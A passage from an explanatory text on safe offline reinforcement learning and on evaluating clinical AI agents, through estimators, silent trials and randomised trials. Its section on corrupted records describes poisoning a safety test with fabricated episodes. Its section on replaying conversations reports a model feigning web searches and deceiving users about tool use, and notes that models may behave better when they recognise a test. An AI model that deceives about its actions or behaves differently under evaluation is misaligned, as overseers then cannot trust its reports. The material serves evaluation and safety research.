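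*Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas, 2015) illustrates the bound with an example from advertising. Visitors clicked on 0.432% of the advertisements that the existing policy chose. From 100,000 recorded episodes, the best estimate for a new policy was 0.484%, with a 95% lower bound of 0.447%. The new policy therefore passed the test, although the bound supported a relative gain of only about 3%, compared with 12% for the best estimate. The new policy's true rate was 0.496%.

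Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound. The strictest caps very large weighted returns and makes no assumption about how the rest are distributed. The second, a t-test, assumes the average weighted return follows a normal distribution. The third, the bootstrap, estimates the distribution of that average by repeatedly resampling the data. The last two need fewer records, but they can exceed the permitted error rate because their assumptions are only approximately true.

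In a simulated task, a car had to climb out of a valley. With 50 episodes, the strictest bound never allowed a change of policy. With 900, it allowed an improvement, and mixing the new policy with the existing one reduced the number of episodes needed to 400. With 5,000, all three bounds led to an optimal policy. The researchers also tested a version that repeats the test as new data arrive, using the car task, a small grid and an advertising problem based on a company's records. With the bootstrap, this version could guarantee improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Policies that wrongly passed the test made up less than 0.6% of results in the car task, and there were none in the other two.

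These are short or simple tasks, so they avoid many of the problems of long episodes. The guarantee also assumes that future episodes will resemble the recorded ones and that the evaluator knows the behaviour policy's probabilities. The high-dose policy in the frailty example would easily pass, because its estimated return of 0.72 exceeds the baseline's 0.6 and more data would only tighten the bound.

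### Seldonian algorithms

A policy can raise the average return and still cause more of a particular harm. In 2019, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the test to any harm that a user can measure. They named the resulting algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. Such an algorithm, a, takes data D and returns a policy a(D) that satisfies

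$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

The function g measures undesirable behaviour, and a value above zero means there is too much of it. For an insulin policy, g could be the expected increase in low blood sugar compared with the current treatment. A doctor can set this limit without knowing how blood sugar would respond to every possible policy. The user can add several limits, each with its own δ. High Confidence Policy Improvement is a special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a lower return.

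The probability in the formula refers to the data. With δ at 5%, at most one data set in twenty would lead the algorithm to return a policy that increases low blood sugar on average, but this does not mean that 95% of patients are safe.

The researchers tested the Seldonian algorithm on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes, for whom a policy calculates the insulin dose before each meal. A standard algorithm lost reward whenever blood sugar fell too low, yet it often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements using one to five months of data.

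This result supports stating a limit separately from the reward, because the standard algorithm also had an incentive to avoid low blood sugar. That algorithm relied on noisy estimates of how well its policies would perform, and no test stopped it when the estimates were wrong. The framework still offers no protection against a harm that nobody thought to measure, as its designers acknowledge.

### Keeping the baseline where data are thin

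A test of the whole policy wastes good evidence if the policy is excellent in common situations and doubtful in rare ones. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, decides separately for each state and action. If the records contain an action fewer than N times in a given state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for it:

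$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if } N(s,a) < N$$

SPIBB keeps the baseline's probability for any action that is too rare in the records to judge, and gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the baseline gives a low dose 50% of the time, a medium dose 30% and a high dose 20%, and the high dose is too rare to judge. SPIBB leaves the high dose at 20%. If the medium dose looks better than the low one, it gets the remaining 80%.

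Laroche and colleagues prove that the new policy is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the baseline. The proof requires far more data than the method needs in practice. The paper includes a standard formula for how much data would guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a policy optimised without SPIBB's restriction loses no more than 0.1. For a problem with 25 states, four actions, a maximum return of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the formula gives about 8 million records of every action in every state.

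The experiments used thresholds between 5 and 100, so their results are evidence about typical performance, not an application of the proof. On a small grid where moves sometimes went in an unintended direction, the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Laroche and colleagues repeated the training on 100,000 random data sets and looked at the worst 1% of results. Even these were generally no worse than the baseline, except with a low threshold and only ten recorded episodes. Higher thresholds made the policy more cautious.

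SPIBB handles long episodes better than High Confidence Policy Improvement, which uses importance sampling. The data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, whereas the possible loss in SPIBB's theorem grows only linearly. However, unlike importance sampling, SPIBB relies on the recorded state to predict what happens next. It also requires counting how often each state occurs, which is difficult with medical records because no two patients have identical charts. For large problems, Laroche and colleagues replace the counts with estimates of how familiar a state is.

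Later work reduces the data needed or adds protection. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses known relations between transition probabilities, so that records from one state can inform estimates for another. The offline shield of Galesloot and colleagues restricts which actions safe policy improvement may choose.

### Testing without splitting the data

Holding back records for a test leaves fewer for finding a good policy. When the differences between policies are small, a policy that looks safe on one part of the data often fails on the other. Researchers can avoid the split by testing every candidate on all the data, but they must then make each test stricter to allow for the number of tests. With thousands of candidates, the tests may become so strict that hardly any policies pass.

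Safe noisy policy learning (SNPL; Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) uses the same records to choose a policy and to evaluate it, by adding random noise to the selection. It calculates a lower bound for each policy, adds noise to the bounds and to a threshold, and shortlists a few policies whose noisy bounds exceed the noisy threshold. It then calculates somewhat stricter bounds, without noise, for the shortlisted policies and returns the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does.

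Because of the noise, changing any one record barely affects the probability of a given shortlist. With 12,000 records and the paper's settings, that probability changes by at most about 0.09%. A selection that depends so little on individual records cannot closely fit their random errors, so a small correction keeps the test valid.

Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on records from a randomised experiment at a technology company, using it to choose who should receive text messages. Each of the 2,949 candidate policies was acceptable only if it kept at least as many users as the baseline and raised costs by at most 50%. SNPL never returned a policy that broke these limits. With 12,000 records and the strictest kind of bound, it found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of runs, compared with at most 34% for the alternatives.

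In a synthetic test with 2,500 candidates, SNPL found a policy in only 20% of runs, while testing all candidates with stricter bounds found one in 54%. SNPL's advantage in the text-message data probably came from the large number of policies and the small differences between them.

The same experiments show that approximate bounds are dangerous with little data. With 500 records or fewer, one version of data splitting returned unacceptable policies up to 44% of the time, although the permitted rate was 10%. That version used three quarters of the records to choose a policy, which left at most 125 to test it.

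### Policies that abstain

Two policies may do equally well on the records but disagree about certain patients. For example, one might treat everyone over 60 and the other everyone over 65. The data then provide little reason to prefer either policy for patients between these ages. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) lets the learned policy abstain in such cases.

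Their algorithm uses half of its training data to find the best policy and others that are nearly as good. It turns each of these into a policy that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among them. It scores each abstention as the average value of the two treatments plus a small bonus, p. A larger p leads to more abstention.

For safe improvement, the baseline decides whenever the learned policy abstains. The researchers tried five bonus sizes, from 0 to 0.2. They tested the resulting policies on separate data until one beat the baseline, using stricter bounds to account for up to five tests. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of false improvements stayed at or below the permitted 5%. With 1,000 records or more, the method found improvements more often than High Confidence Policy Improvement and produced larger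 gains. With 500 or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated value worked better.

Abstention could suit a hospital, where a doctor can decide the uncertain cases. But Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm handles only two treatments, and they leave continuous doses to future work. Both their algorithm and SNPL also handle only one decision per person. An insulin agent makes a series of decisions in which each dose affects the next state, so neither method, in its present form, could certify it.

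### Corrupted records

A safety test also assumes that the records are genuine. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas calculated how many false records would make a bad policy pass. They used a diabetes simulator and a policy with an average score of 0.145, below the baseline's 0.218. An imaginary attacker added false episodes to 1,500 genuine ones, giving each false episode the highest possible return and the largest possible weight.

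One false episode was enough to defeat a test that used weighted importance sampling. This method divides by the total weight, so one record with a very large weight can determine almost the whole estimate. A test that used ordinary importance sampling failed after 49 false episodes.

The number 49 comes from the safety margin that the test subtracts from the average weighted return. For 1,549 episodes at 95% confidence, the margin is 3.11% of the largest possible weighted return. Each false episode raises the average by 1/1,549 of that largest return, so 49 of them raise it by 3.16%, slightly more than the margin.

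Ozisik and Thomas point out that, even without an attack on a hospital, a wrongly configured insulin pump could produce 49 bad records in a morning. The effective sample size gives some warning, since it would drop to about 1 in the first case and 49 in the second. But it is often low for genuine records too, so it cannot be used to tell whether the data are false.

Their remedy, Panacea, caps the weights. The user specifies how many records might be corrupt and how much they may raise the lower bound, and the algorithm calculates the cap from these two numbers. With a strict setting, the weighted test in the diabetes simulator didn't fail until the researchers added 65 false episodes. The ordinary test withstood about 150, the most they added. With a loose setting, the cap had no effect, and a single false episode again made the weighted test fail.

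Capping also reduces the weight of genuine records, which lowers the bound and makes the test reject more good policies. The protection holds only if the user does not underestimate the number of corrupt records. Hospitals can estimate this number by checking a random sample of records against the original charts, but a small sample could miss a fault that affected hundreds of records in a single ward or week.

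## Silent trials and retrospective comparisons

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform before anyone has followed it. Before giving an agent any control, developers can also compare its choices with what doctors did, ask experts to judge them, or run the agent on live data with its advice hidden. Few medical agents are tested on live data. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning and found that only three had tested their agent prospectively on patients. Two others had used a simulator, and the remaining 45 had relied on past records alone.

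### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels), but the right doses for an individual patient are uncertain. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented an agent that recommends both doses for each four-hour period.

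The study's main database covered 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital. The researchers grouped patients' measurements into a finite set of states and divided doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions. Returns ranged from −100 to +100, with a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty otherwise. The researchers trained 500 versions of the agent on 80% of the admissions, then used weighted importance sampling on the rest to choose the version with the highest lower confidence bound. On 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, that version had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. The agent recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave, and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

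Testing at other hospitals guards against a lucky pick from the 500 versions, but it doesn't address confounding. The estimate is also suspiciously large. If survival scores 100 and death −100, an average of 84.5 means that at most about 8% of patients would die, roughly half the 16.4% who died in those hospitals. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of clinicians using a tool based on the AI Clinician, cites a similar estimate, a fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%. Halving mortality by adjusting two familiar treatments would be extraordinary, given that Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to find new treatments that reduce sepsis deaths had uniformly failed.

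The team also argued that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave doses close to the agent's, and rose as the doses diverged in either direction. A harmful policy can produce a similar pattern. For example, doctors might give a low dose to 800 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die, and a high dose to 200 gravely ill patients, of whom 40% die. A policy that recommends the low dose for everyone would match the doctors' treatment only for the mildly ill. Mortality would then be 5% where doctors agreed with the policy and 40% where they did not, even though a hospital that adopted it would undertreat the 200 patients in most danger.

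The paper called for prospective trials. But Imperial College London's announcement, *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, reported that the system had made more reliable treatment decisions than human doctors, although it had not influenced the treatment of any patient in the study.

### Minimal treatment for the sickest

Agents do learn policies like the one in the invented example. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski, Celi and Faisal of the AI Clinician team, reported this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018). They applied a standard algorithm, not the AI Clinician itself, to records of 19,275 sepsis patients from the same hospital database. The policies it learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the most severe organ failure.

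Doctors had treated most of these patients aggressively, and many had died anyway. The records included almost no equally sick patients who had gone untreated, so there was little evidence of how badly patients would do without treatment. The algorithm therefore rated leaving them untreated above treatments with known poor results. An intensive care doctor would spot this mistake at once, but an evaluator who looked only at the policy's estimated value might not.

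The set of actions available to an agent can also distort its policy. When the researchers let an agent decide only whether to intubate, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. The excess disappeared once the agent could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

The recommendations were also unstable. The researchers sorted patients' measurements into 100 clusters, trained a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician's 500 versions also came from 500 different clusterings, so a hospital should ask how often the next-best versions would have recommended the same dose as the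 selected one.

The estimators also failed to show which policy was best. Over 50 random splits of the data, the spread of the unweighted estimates was many orders of magnitude larger than the possible range of −100 to +100. An estimate from a fitted model varied far less but was too optimistic. It put the value of the agent's policy at about 70, although a policy under which every patient survived would score only about 50 after discounting, unless patients also left intensive care much sooner. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the agent's apparent advantage over the doctors disappeared.

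The AI Clinician team first responded with *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), which gave more details of the method, partly because the work had to satisfy both intensive care doctors and machine learning researchers. However, more detail about a retrospective method cannot supply the missing untreated patients. The team's later studies, described below, showed doctors the agent's doses.

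### Time steps that reverse cause and effect

The AI Clinician divides a patient's stay into four-hour steps, a common practice in sepsis research. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 put irregular records into fixed intervals. This simplifies the mathematics but can scramble the order of events.

For example, a patient's glucose reaches 250 mg/dL at 9:00 and a nurse raises the insulin at 9:10. If researchers treat 8:00 to 12:00 as one time step, they usually pair the insulin change with readings from the previous step, so that the agent cannot use later readings. The high reading then appears to come after the extra insulin, as if the insulin had caused it. In intensive care records, Frost and colleagues found this reversal in more than 70% of cases where a reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same step.

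They then tested the effect of fixed intervals in a simulated trial with 30 virtual diabetes patients. They trained three offline algorithms on the same data, either with its original timing or grouped into fixed intervals. With four-hour steps, all three agents did worse than the policy that had produced the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on data grouped into two-hour or four-hour steps nevertheless predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times those the agents achieved. With the original timing, its predictions were reasonably accurate, and the two algorithms designed to improve on the policy that had produced the data, conservative and implicit Q-learning, did so.

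The simulator chose the times between decisions at random, whereas real nurses act sooner when a patient deteriorates, so the size of the effect may differ in a hospital. But in any setting, if developers and evaluators prepare the records in the same way, the evaluation will repeat the agent's errors instead of exposing them.

### Comparison with experts

Experts can judge an agent's choices without relying on the estimators. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* presents GLUCOSE, an agent that sets insulin doses for patients during their first day after heart surgery. The researchers tested it on 920 patients from the database that supplied its training records and on 649 from a multicentre database, where its estimated advantage over the clinicians was smaller. Some of that drop may reflect how the researchers selected the agent,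 because they trained 200 models and kept the one with the best lower bound on the same 920 patients.

They then took ten patients from each database and asked two senior endocrinologists for the best hourly doses. The table shows how far other doses were from the endocrinologists' average.

| Source of the doses | Average difference, internal patients | Average difference, external patients |
|---|---|---|
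| GLUCOSE | 0.90 units | 1.90 units |
| Clinicians who treated the patients | 1.97 units | 2.24 units |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.82 units | 1.58 units |
| Junior intensive care doctors | 1.15 units | 2.15 units |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 units | 2.28 units |

GLUCOSE came significantly closer to the endocrinologists than the treating clinicians had. As a test of real use, the comparison favours GLUCOSE less than it may seem to, because the agent was given only the present state, while the endocrinologists had hindsight from the full record of doses and glucose levels. The other doctors and the nurse practitioners in the table had the same hindsight, and none of their differences from GLUCOSE was statistically significant.

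Finally, two more senior intensive care doctors rated all the dosing plans for safety, effectiveness and acceptability without knowing who had written them. Without this blinding, they might have rated a plan higher or lower because a computer wrote it. GLUCOSE's ratings were comparable to or better than those of every human group. No patient received the agent's doses, so the panel rated only their expected effects. The sample also contained few of the most important events. About 7.6% of patients in the main database had an episode of low glucose, so a group of 20 would include one or two.

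Expert review is most useful where the agent's recommendations differ from clinicians' decisions. For GLUCOSE, the largest differences occurred at glucose levels near 140 mg/dL, the bottom of the recommended range. There, clinicians at the original hospital gave an average of 5.9 units and the agent recommended 1.8. The smaller dose looks sensible, but only treating patients with it can show how often it lets glucose rise too high.

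Wang and colleagues tested the Shanghai insulin agent, RL-DITR, in stages, starting with past records. On those records, its doses had an average error of 1.10 units, lower than that of other deep learning models and standard clinical methods. In the next stage, it did better than junior and intermediate-level physicians in a blinded expert review and in dosing error, where it averaged 1.18 units. The team used it to treat 16 patients only after these two stages.

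Average daily glucose in those patients fell from about 200 to 155 mg/dL, which met the target set in advance. The result showed that the agent could work on a ward under supervision. But the trial had no comparison group, and glucose often improves in hospital, where patients eat regular meals and staff adjust their insulin every day. Ying and colleagues needed a randomised trial to find out how much of the improvement was due to the agent.

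### VentPilot and the meaning of agreement

Mechanical ventilators keep patients alive but can injure their lungs if the settings are wrong. On 1 October 2026, Lee and colleagues published VentPilot in the *Journal of Intensive Care*. VentPilot is an offline reinforcement learning system that recommends ventilator settings. They used records of 4,296 adults: 3,002 to develop the system, 283 to test it at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 to test it at the Mayo Clinic.

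Patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's advice had 5.0 more ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator within a fixed period) in Seoul and 3.1 more at the Mayo Clinic. In Nonalgorithmic's commentary *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, points out that agreement with an algorithm may be more common in patients who are easier to manage.

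An invented example shows how this alone could produce a gap of five days. Half of all patients are straightforward and average 20 ventilator-free days, while the other half are difficult and average 10. The settings don't affect either average. Doctors' choices resemble the advice for 75% of straightforward patients but only 25% of difficult ones, who need unusual settings. Patients whose care resembles the advice then average 17.5 ventilator-free days, and the rest average 12.5.

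Lee and colleagues weighted the patients to make the groups more alike, but weighting cannot correct for an unmeasured confounder, such as a doctor's impression that a patient is tiring. Fitted Q-evaluation also favoured VentPilot, but it has the same weakness.

Researchers could look for hidden differences between the groups by checking whether agreement also correlates with something the settings cannot have caused, such as blood results from before ventilation began. If it does, even after weighting, the groups differed from the start. Finding no such correlation would make the association between agreement and outcomes more credible, but would not prove a benefit.

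Showing that VentPilot benefits patients would require randomly assigning patients or wards to care with or without its advice. Analysts would then have to compare all patients by assigned group, including those whose doctors ignored the advice. If they compared only those whose doctors followed it, the original problem would return. Such a trial would measure the effect of providing the system, which a hospital needs to know before adopting it.

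### What live data reveal

A silent trial tests an agent on current patients instead of old records, at no added risk to them. *Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)* (Theilen, Huhle and colleagues, 2026) describes one that began recruiting in May 2025 and should finish at the end of 2027. The agent, another ventilator system, learned by conservative Q-learning from 10,057 intensive care stays in three public databases. The trial will run it on 530 patients in four European intensive care units. A separate computer at each site stores its recommendations, and the staff never see them. Because the trial does not change patients' care, it can include pregnant patients and others whom trials usually exclude.

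Running an agent on live data exposes problems that a prepared data set hides, such as missing inputs and late results. Arterial oxygen saturation was available 97.7% of the time in one of IntelliLung's training databases but only 54% in another. In a hospital that rarely records it, the agent would have to use an old value or none. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the AI Clinician had used some laboratory values that doctors would not yet have had when they made their decisions. An agent on a live feed would have to make its recommendations without those values.

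Silent trials also reveal odd recommendations, such as a setting that swings back and forth every few minutes or falls outside medical guidelines. A clinician reviewing the log can trace these to a faulty sensor, a wrong unit or the policy itself before anyone acts on them.

IntelliLung's main measure is the share of time that the staff's settings fall within the range the agent recommends. Because the agent's inputs include the current settings, which staff may leave unchanged for hours, a useless program that only repeated those settings would agree with the staff almost perfectly. Theilen and colleagues will also use a more demanding test, recording whether the agent and the staff change settings in the same direction and how far apart in time the changes occur.

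The team has set no minimum level of agreement, so the main result will describe the agent but give no basis for passing or failing it. They argue that neither current practice nor the guidelines are a gold standard, and that some disagreements may mean the agent is safer than the staff. This is a good reason not to require full agreement, but it doesn't justify having no pass criteria, because some limits need no gold standard. A hospital could set limits beforehand on how often the agent fails to produce a recommendation, or on how many recommendations break an agreed safety rule.

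The AI Clinician has followed a similar route. Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to run it in shadow mode in two British hospital trusts and then show its advice to clinicians. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of the registry entry for the next study, reports that the first study showed off-duty intensive care doctors batches of patient data with names replaced by codes. This checked the system's recommended doses using data from current British patients, but off-duty review is a less demanding test than continuous use at the bedside.

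The next study was to run the agent beside patients in four London intensive care units and log missing data, delays and outages. Its designers also planned to ask doctors whether they would intervene if the machine gave the dose automatically. This is a better safety question than whether they agree with the dose, because a doctor may disagree slightly with many doses but want to stop only a few. It is unclear whether the study took place. In June 2026, AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, another copy of the entry, listed the study's status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

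### Untaken actions and the response of staff

A silent trial cannot show the result of an action that nobody took. If IntelliLung recommends a lower pressure and the doctor keeps the higher one, the data only show how the patient did on the higher one. An hour later, the agent makes its next recommendation for a patient whose condition has been shaped by the doctor's choice. If the agent's settings would have let part of a lung collapse over six hours, the log contains neither the collapse nor the agent's response to it. Theilen and colleagues plan to compare survival and ventilator-free days between patients with high and low agreement between doctor and agent. They are right to call this exploratory, because it has the same weakness as the VentPilot comparison.

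Hiding the advice also prevents researchers from learning how staff would use it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this with a system that ranks treatments by the predicted death rate of similar patients. The system does not use reinforcement learning, but it recommends the same treatments as the AI Clinician, and the researchers evaluated it with the same estimator. On records of 6,928 patients, its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors'. This overall average hid weak advice for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, the cases where doctors most need help. For them, the policy scored 2.98 points lower than the doctors'. That shortfall could have been chance, but the drop compared with other patients was statistically significant.

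The researchers then gave six difficult written cases to 228 critical care physicians and had a panel of five sepsis experts grade every possible decision. The physicians saw the system's advice in one of three forms, chosen at random.

| Advice shown | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
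| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation. When it was poor, they often picked a better neighbouring dose, perhaps because disagreeing with it made them look at the case again. But they also copied it, choosing the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who saw no recommendation. The increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

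None of the three forms of advice produced a statistically significant improvement over no advice. But a single recommendation produced significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid, which shows that the same model can lead to different decisions depending on how its advice is displayed. A retrospective test or a silent trial would have given all three versions the same score. Deciding on written cases is also easier than deciding on a ward, where a physician may have several deteriorating patients and an alarm sounding. A supervised trial on real patients has to measure how physicians respond to the advice under those conditions.

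### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

Developers of language models can run a similar comparison on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's method, Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes the old model's reply at some point in each, and has the unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new replies for misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and later checks the forecast against real use.

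Over three successive releases in the GPT-5 series, there were 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in seven. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from about 64% to almost 100%. Its accuracy was 84% when the researchers also counted other misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tools, whose rate had changed by at least that factor.

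Predicting the size of a change was harder. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the live one. Overall, assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well as the simulation, since many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was more useful for the categories that changed substantially.

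Simulated conversations are clearly more realistic than written tests, which is an advantage because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked a model to distinguish tests from real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For traditional evaluations, the figure was at least 98.9%.

A lie is visible in a model's reply, so Deployment Simulation can estimate a rate of harm, which a silent trial of a ventilator agent cannot do. This advantage shrinks when a model acts through tools, because the effect of an action such as deleting a file depends on what the file contained. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of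 the code and records of earlier tool use, a model asked to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

The method generates only the next reply, so it does not show how users would react or what the model would do after that. It is also a poor way to find very rare failures. A failure that occurs in one out of ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

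## Randomised trials and switchback experiments

A silent trial cannot show what would have happened if doctors had followed the agent, and past records mix the effect of a treatment with the reasons for giving it. Random assignment deals with both problems. Some patients get the treatment the agent chooses, so its effects can be observed, and chance alone decides which ones. In the earlier example, assigning doses by coin toss would have given each dose group about the same share of frail patients, even though nobody recorded who was frail, so the useless high dose would not have looked better.

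### Randomising patients or single decisions

In the simplest design, researchers assign each patient to the agent or to the baseline policy for the whole trial. This compares the two policies in full, including the delayed effects of early decisions, but researchers cannot tell from it which of the agent's decisions helped.

A micro-randomised trial randomises every decision instead. For example, an app might toss a weighted coin each day to decide whether to send a suggestion, as the first version of HeartSteps did at each decision point. A hundred people over 60 days then provide 6,000 randomised decisions. Let A be 1 if the app sends a suggestion and 0 if not, p the probability of sending one, and Y an outcome measured soon afterwards, such as steps in the next hour. The average immediate effect over N decisions is

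$$\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{A_i Y_i}{p_i} - \frac{(1-A_i)\,Y_i}{1-p_i}\right)$$

This is importance sampling again, but the researchers set the probabilities themselves and do not have to estimate them from doctors' behaviour.

The formula captures only short-term effects. A daily message could add 50 steps each time and still annoy people enough that they delete the app after a month. Gazi and colleagues point out that the risk of harming, burdening or losing people limits how much an agent can explore. With insulin, researchers could randomise only between doses that doctors consider acceptable, so the trial would not test the agent's most unusual recommendations.

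### The insulin trial

Ying and colleagues randomised 149 adults with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes on the endocrinology wards of three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, 75 patients received doses recommended by a computer system, and 74 received doses set by senior physicians with more than ten years' experience. Doctors overrode 8 of the system's 760 recommendations, or about 1%.

The system was a separate program from the same hospital as Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning agent, which earlier sections mistook it for. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, the system's developers used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to mimic the doses of senior endocrinologists. This is supervised learning, so there is no reward. In *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) report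 building the model from the records of 3,275 patients and testing it on 23 others without a comparison group.

The randomised trial is therefore not evidence for reinforcement learning. The evidence from treating patients with Wang and colleagues' agent still comes from the uncontrolled trial with 16 patients. Ying and colleagues do not report whether they kept their model fixed during the trial. If they changed it halfway, the result would be an average over two versions. The design is still a useful example because a randomised trial works the same way however developers trained the policy.

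The main outcome was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, which a sensor under the skin measured continuously. Patients did not see the sensor data, and doctors based doses on finger-prick readings taken before meals and at bedtime, not the sensor data, so nobody could adjust doses to suit the main outcome. Patients did not know which group they were in, but their doctors did.

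Patients on the system's doses had glucose in the target range 76.4% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the senior physicians' patients. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Time spent with low glucose was similar in the two groups.

### Non-inferiority

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new policy is worse than the existing one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin here was 6 percentage points, or 86 minutes a day, and the system passed. But the interval includes zero, so the trial did not show that the system was better than the physicians. The table shows other possible results with the same margin.

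| 95% confidence interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −2.7 to 8.0 (the actual result) | Non-inferior, but not shown to be better |
| 1 to 9 | Non-inferior and better |
| −8 to 3 | Inconclusive |
| −5 to −1 | Non-inferior, although worse |

The last row follows from the definition, although it looks odd. A hospital might accept slightly worse control if the system freed senior endocrinologists for other patients. It should then compare each later version with the physicians as well as with the previous version, because five successive versions could each lose 5 points and still pass against their predecessor, for a total loss of 25.

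The margin largely determines how many patients a trial needs. With a standard deviation σ and a margin Δ, the number per group is about

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The two constants correspond to a 2.5% chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the physicians. Ying and colleagues expected a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives 63 patients per group. Allowing for about 10% dropout, they planned for 142 in total. A margin of 3 points would have required four times as many patients, so a wide margin is always tempting.

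The actual standard deviation was between 16 and 17 points. With that much variation, a system as good as the physicians would have had only about a 60% chance of passing. This one passed because its patients happened to do slightly better than the physicians' patients.

In a non-inferiority trial, careless conduct that mixes up the groups makes them more alike and helps the new policy pass, whereas in a trial meant to show that a treatment is better, it hides the benefit. If doctors had overridden most recommendations, for instance, both groups would have received doctors' doses. Doctors overrode so few that this was not a problem here, and the results were consistent when Ying and colleagues analysed only the 68 patients in each group who completed the trial as planned.

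### Harm too rare for the trial to detect

No patient in either group had severe hypoglycaemia, defined as glucose below 40 mg/dL or an episode that required another person's help. By the 3/n rule for tests with no failures, no episodes in 75 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

Suppose that severe episodes affect one patient in 1,000 under senior physicians and one in 100 under the system. In a trial with 75 patients on the system, there would be a 47% chance that none of them had a severe episode. The control group would probably have none either, so the two would look equally safe. If a hospital group then used the system for 10,000 patients, about 90 more of them would have severe episodes than under senior physicians.

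The main outcome, time in range, would not reveal an increase in severe hypoglycaemia. An hour of severe hypoglycaemia lowers one patient's time in range over five days by 0.8 percentage points, and the average over 75 patients by about 0.01 points. Reliably detecting even a tenfold increase directly, from one in 1,000 patients to one in 100, would take more than 1,000 patients per group.

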